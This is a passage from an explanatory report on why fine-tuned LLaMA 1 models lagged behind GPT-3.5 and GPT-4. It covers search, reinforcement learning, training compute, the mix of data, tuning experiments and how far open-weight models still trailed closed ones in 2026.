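| LLaMA 33B, 20 rounds of search | 100 | 88 | 42 |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50 | 63 | 40 |

Sampling ten independent plans barely helped the model, which almost always failed, but search raised its performance above GPT-4's. During the search, software listed the legal moves at each point, and the reward increased as more blocks reached their goal positions. GPT-4 had neither aid and had to write a whole plan in one go.

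On GSM8K, where no such help was available, the advantage was much smaller. LLaMA 33B scored 29.4% with one answer, 46.8% with a vote among 10 answers, and 51.6% with 10 rounds of search followed by a vote. A round of search takes more computation than an ordinary answer, which may explain part of the 4.8-point gain over voting.

RAP searches entirely within the model's own predictions, so a bad move has no effect outside the model. ToolLLaMA's search also raised its scores, but it called real web services, and abandoning a line of reasoning didn't undo the calls already made.

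### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Voting requires extra samples for every question. Training could instead make the model more likely to give its best answer the first time. The main method for this since 2024 has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each solution and rewards only the correct ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the disagreement among researchers over whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

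*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the pattern, because Yue and colleagues found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model occasionally solved.

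Later GSM8K results mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could solve, within 64 samples, all 29 of the problems it had seemed to learn only through training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised single-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that the knowledge was already there, since the untrained model solved 94.5% of problems within 256 attempts. But training also raised the 256-attempt figure, to 96.9%, so it may have added a little. GSM8K is a poor test for new abilities because modern base models can solve nearly all of it given enough tries.

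The evidence for new abilities is better on other tasks. *KARL* (2026) trained agents that search for information, and their best result improved however many attempts they were given. The agents also began solving prompts they had never solved before, although these came from the training data. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine basic skills into new ones, but only if the model already had the basic skills.

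These results are fairly consistent with each other if reinforcement learning needs some correct samples to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that when every sample for a problem fails, there is no correct solution to reinforce. Learning from a stronger model doesn't have this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that it can add new ways of reasoning.

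No published study appears to have applied this kind of reinforcement learning to LLaMA 1. Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, which are much stronger than LLaMA 1. The closest experiment on it is Yuan and colleagues' rejection sampling, which helped the 7B and 13B models but not the 33B one.

LLaMA 1's HumanEval scores roughly indicate how often reinforcement learning would have had correct programs to reward. With 100 tries per problem, the 65B model wrote at least one correct program for 79% of the problems, so there was plenty of room to make its first attempt more reliable. The 7B model wrote none for 63% of the problems, and on problems like those it would have had no correct attempts to learn from.

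## Why the gap to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed wide

The best-supported reason is that LLaMA 1 was a weaker base model. When Wang and colleagues used the same tuning data on Llama 2, GSM8K scores were about 12 points higher. There is weaker evidence for other likely causes, such as limited tuning and developers' early move to Llama 2, because nobody ran the experiments that would separate them. OpenAI also hasn't published the size of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, or the mix of text it trained them on.

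### Training compute

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For LLaMA 65B this gives

6 × (65.2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

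Touvron and colleagues report that this training run took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 graphics processors, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training took 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. It labels the first estimate "speculative" and the second "likely". The table shows how many times more computation each model used than the LLaMA 1 models, by these estimates.

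| LLaMA 1 size | Training operations | GPT-3.5 (estimate) | GPT-4 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 65 times as many | 520 times |
| 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 33 times | 270 times |
| 33B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 10 times | 77 times |
| 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5 times | 38 times |

Most developers tuned the 7B and 13B models, which were much further behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in training compute than the 65B model was. The GPT-3.5 estimate is for a March 2022 version. Epoch AI gives no estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which most researchers tested in 2023 and which OpenAI could have built quite differently.

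The LLaMA 1 models are fairly good evidence that training computation matters, since Meta trained all four on the same mix of text. From 7B to 65B, computation rose about 14-fold, GSM8K rose from 11.0 to 50.9, and HumanEval pass@1 rose from 10.5 to 23.7. At that rate of about 3.5 HumanEval points per doubling of computation, a LLaMA model with GPT-3.5's estimated computation would score about 32, well below the 48.1 that OpenAI published for GPT-3.5.

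According to Epoch AI, training the largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as the estimate for GPT-3.5. PaLM scored 56.5 on GSM8K, close to GPT-3.5's published 57.1, but only 26.2 on HumanEval. If the GPT-3.5 estimate is roughly right, extra computation could explain GPT-3.5's lead over the LLaMA derivatives in grade-school math, but its lead in code needs another explanation.

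### Code and mathematics in the training text

One possible reason for the gap is LLaMA 1's training data. Touvron and colleagues took 82% of the text from general web pages. Only 4.5% was code from GitHub, 2.5% was scientific papers from arXiv, and 2.0% came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on programming and many other subjects. The rest was books and Wikipedia.

Code made up 4.5% of LLaMA 1's training data, or about 63 billion tokens for the two larger models. Meta later trained Code Llama on about 425 billion additional tokens of code, nearly seven times as many. Touvron and colleagues used only 64% of the GitHub code they had collected and filtered, while going through their Wikipedia and book collections more than twice, so a shortage of code wasn't the reason for LLaMA 1's small share.

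The Code Llama results described earlier are good evidence that more code in pretraining would have raised LLaMA's HumanEval scores. For math, the best evidence comes from Minerva, a set of PaLM models that Google trained on a further 38.5 billion tokens from arXiv and mathematical web pages. Comparing each Minerva model with the PaLM model it started from isolates the effect of the extra training.

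| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 33.0 | 4.4 |
| Minerva 62B | 52.4 | 27.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 8.8 |
| Minerva 540B | 68.5 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 50.9 | 10.6 |

LLaMA 65B nearly matched the 62B Minerva on GSM8K but scored 17 points lower on MATH, so the lack of specialised text seems to have hurt it much more on competition problems than on grade-school ones. The amount of scientific text can't fully explain the gap, since the 2.5% of LLaMA's training text that was scientific comes to about 35 billion tokens, close to Minerva's 38.5 billion. Minerva was also trained on mathematical web pages, and its math text came in a separate stage at the end of training.

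It is harder to say whether OpenAI's models owed their lead to such data. Epoch AI lists code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for programming, and text-davinci-002 as versions of the same GPT-3.5 model. This suggests that code was prominent in GPT-3.5's training, but the listing doesn't include the amount of code used.

### The same tuning data on different base models

Wang and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on the base model, tuning several models of similar size on the Tülu data. This table gives the models' scores before tuning, where available, and after it.

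| Base model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.18 trillion | – → 13.5 | – → 8.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | – → 16.0 | – → 20.9 |
| LLaMA 1 7B | 1.0 trillion | 10.0 → 25.0 | 20.5 → 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 12.0 → 37.0 | 26.8 → 33.9 |
| LLaMA 1 13B | 1.0 trillion | 14.5 → 40.5 | 28.6 → 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 trillion | 25.0 → 53.0 | 32.5 → 38.9 |

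Replacing LLaMA 1 with Llama 2 raised the GSM8K score after tuning by 12.0 points at 7B and 12.5 at 13B. The tuning data, number of parameters and test were the same, so the gain must have come from something Meta changed in pretraining the base model. Meta doubled the number of tokens for these sizes, changed the data and lengthened the context, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes caused the gain.

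Tuning accounted for much more of Llama 2's 12-point lead at 7B than at 13B. At 13B, Llama 2 was 10.5 points ahead before tuning, and tuning added only 2 more. At 7B, the untuned models were 2 points apart, and the other 10 points appeared after tuning. An untuned score can therefore understate how good a base model is, because some of the model's ability shows up only once it has learned to work through a problem in the expected way.

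Wang and colleagues used 200 GSM8K problems, so each of these GSM8K differences is about two and a half times its standard error. They are unlikely to be due to chance, especially since they go in the same direction at both model sizes. The HumanEval differences (4.8 points at 7B and 3.0 at 13B) are small enough to be noise.

Switching the base model to Llama 2 closed 24% of the remaining gap between Tülu and ChatGPT on GSM8K at 7B, and 35% at 13B. On HumanEval pass@10, it closed only 8% at 7B and 6% at 13B. A somewhat better general base model evidently wasn't enough to close the coding gap.

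This experiment is weaker evidence about the largest models, because Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 only at 7B and 13B. Meta doubled the number of training tokens for those sizes but raised it by only 43% between LLaMA 65B and Llama 2 70B.

### Could practice on the tests explain it?

A rival explanation is that newer models look better mainly because their developers prepared them for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". A developer might add more multiple-choice questions or worked math problems to the training data because benchmarks contain similar ones. Unlike leakage, this is legitimate, but it makes an older model trained without such preparation look worse than it is.

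Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing it. They applied the correction to open base models on MMLU and GSM8K, comparing models from before November 2023 with later ones. The newer models had scored higher for a given amount of pretraining computation, but this advantage largely disappeared after the correction. On MMLU, they found that old and new models then followed the same scaling law relating computation to accuracy.

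This seriously challenges the idea that developers simply became better at pretraining, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim that LLaMA 1 was held back by its base. LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 both came out before November 2023, so the comparison of old and new models doesn't test them against each other. The Tülu experiment does, and it already includes a correction of this kind, because both generations were tuned on data that included GSM8K's training problems. Llama 2 still came out 12 points ahead.

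Under a shared scaling law, Llama 2 7B should still do better than LLaMA 1 7B after the correction for unequal practice, because it was trained with twice the computation. If OpenAI's models followed the same law, their extra computation would give them a lead over LLaMA 1 too. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this, because it would require tuning the base versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

GPT-4 had trained on part of the GSM8K training set, which may explain some of its lead on that benchmark. Comparing it with LLaMA models that had also trained on the set gives a rough estimate of how much. The best fine-tuned 65B model scored 59.7, which cut the gap to GPT-4 from 41 points to 32, so most of the lead remained.

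Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't use HumanEval or any agent benchmark, so the rival explanation is untested where LLaMA 1 derivatives were furthest behind.

### How little tuning LLaMA 1 received

Developers in 2023 had little data for tuning models on reasoning, coding or agent tasks. Of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, one was made for chain-of-thought reasoning and one for code, and none consisted of recorded agent tasks. Wang and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning because open resources for it were still rare.

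The fine-tuning datasets were also small. The seven datasets in the Tülu mix total about 330 million tokens, based on the average lengths that Wang and colleagues report. Two passes over them amount to less than a thousandth of the text in LLaMA's pretraining. Developers also had little time. The Vicuna Team announced its first model on 30 March 2023, 34 days after Meta released LLaMA. OpenAI had 218 days between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), though it spent some of that time on safety testing.

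It is uncertain whether a larger effort would have closed much more of the gap. Training on narrow tool tasks brought LLaMA 1 close to GPT-4 on a few of them, so better data could help. But more general tuning sometimes lowered scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the untuned 65B model scored 58.1. Wang and colleagues tried three data mixes at that size, and all of them lowered the score, to between 54.4 and 55.8. ChatGPT scored 66.1 and GPT-4 88.0.

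Money and reinforcement learning weren't enough on their own either. Meta used reinforcement learning from human ratings to make the Llama 2 chat models, and the best of them scored only 0.78 on AgentBench, about a third of GPT-3.5's score. But that training rewarded the answers people preferred, not task completion, so training on agent tasks might have worked better.

### The early move to Llama 2

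Developers had LLaMA 1 for less than five months before Llama 2 replaced it. The newer models were better, and their licence was less restrictive. Most of the ambitious math, code and agent projects that followed, including MetaMath, WizardCoder 34B and the later ToolLLaMA, used Llama 2 or Code Llama.

As a result, the best LLaMA 1 scores are probably below what the models could have achieved. On GSM8K, LLaMA 1 65B scored about 5 points less than Llama 2 70B with Yuan and colleagues' method. Llama 2 70B reached 82.3 with the MetaMath data. If the gap had stayed the same, a rough guess is that LLaMA 1 65B would have scored about 77 with that data, roughly level with GPT-3.5.

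The remaining gap to GPT-3.5 in grade-school math may have been largely due to unfinished work. That explanation doesn't fit the gap to GPT-4, or the results on MATH, where even MetaMath 70B stayed behind GPT-3.5. In code, WizardLM's LLaMA 1 scores stop at 30B, so it is unknown how much its harder instructions would have improved the 65B model.

### When open models caught up

Open models did catch up when developers started from better base models, as expected if the base model was the main obstacle, though the date they caught up depends on the measure.

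Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which LLaMA 65B scores 109.3. The table pairs OpenAI's models from 2023 with open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that reached about the same score.

| OpenAI model | Score | Open-weight model | Score | Released | Computation relative to LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
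| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 112.9 | Llama 2 70B | 113.1 | July 2023 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 117.9 | Mixtral 8x7B | 117.7 | December 2023 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.8 | Llama 3 70B | 122.7 | April 2024 | 14 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.0 | Qwen2-72B | 125.7 | June 2024 | 5 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.0 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.1 | July 2024 | 69 times |

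By this measure, open models matched GPT-3.5 in the second half of 2023 and GPT-4 between April and July 2024, 13 to 16 months after GPT-4's release. The scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's interval for the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo runs from 108.8 to 121.5, which includes LLaMA 65B's score. Averaging over many benchmarks also hides LLaMA's particular weakness in code.

Cloutier and colleagues found a longer delay using a narrower measure, which combined GSM8K, HumanEval and two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They set the best result of the period to 100 and scored every model relative to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. They concluded that the gap closed in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. Because that model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10 points, an open model outside their selection may well have caught up earlier. Still, the large gap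 they found in July 2023 fits the earlier results better than Epoch AI's near-tie does.

On individual tests, specialised models such as MetaMath 70B and WizardCoder 34B had already caught up with GPT-3.5 in 2023.

None of these models was a LLaMA 1 derivative. This suggests that closing the gap required a new base model, but doesn't prove it, because hardly anyone was still trying to do so with LLaMA 1.

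New base models didn't always improve because of more computation. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, used seven times as much computation as LLaMA 65B and scored 111.1, less than two points above it. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, used only about 11% more than LLaMA 65B and scored 117.4. That amount of computation implies roughly 3 trillion training tokens, so 01.AI trained a model half the size of LLaMA 65B on about twice as much text.

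Microsoft's phi-3-mini, from April 2024, is a more extreme case. It scored 116.6, compared with 99.6 for LLaMA 13B, using slightly less computation. Better-chosen training text probably accounts for some of that difference, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' explanation is also most plausible for this kind of improvement, because by 2024 developers knew very well which tests their models would face.

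### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. It measured the lag each day by finding the last date on which the best available model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model had to score higher, the average would be six months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, but GPT-4 stayed ahead for longer than that.

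The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a simpler method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as an open model to the release of the open model's weights, using the same version of one index throughout. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis, most major open models were two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

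An open model's lag behind closed models, measured at its release, grows until the next open model appears. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Agent tasks, where LLaMA 1 derivatives did worst, no longer stand out as much. Mozilla put open-weight models' lag at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It based the estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in computer security higher, at six to seven months.

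These figures may be too optimistic, because developers can prepare for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI also notes that closed labs don't always release their strongest models, which would make the true lag longer.

The open models that have since narrowed the gap come from companies that pretrain their own base models on a large scale, not from cheap fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about ten times as much computation for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, as Meta used for LLaMA 65B. Such models can also be hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla found that the best open model able to run on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind the leader on a widely used index. In 2023,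 a single graphics processor was enough to tune the largest LLaMA.
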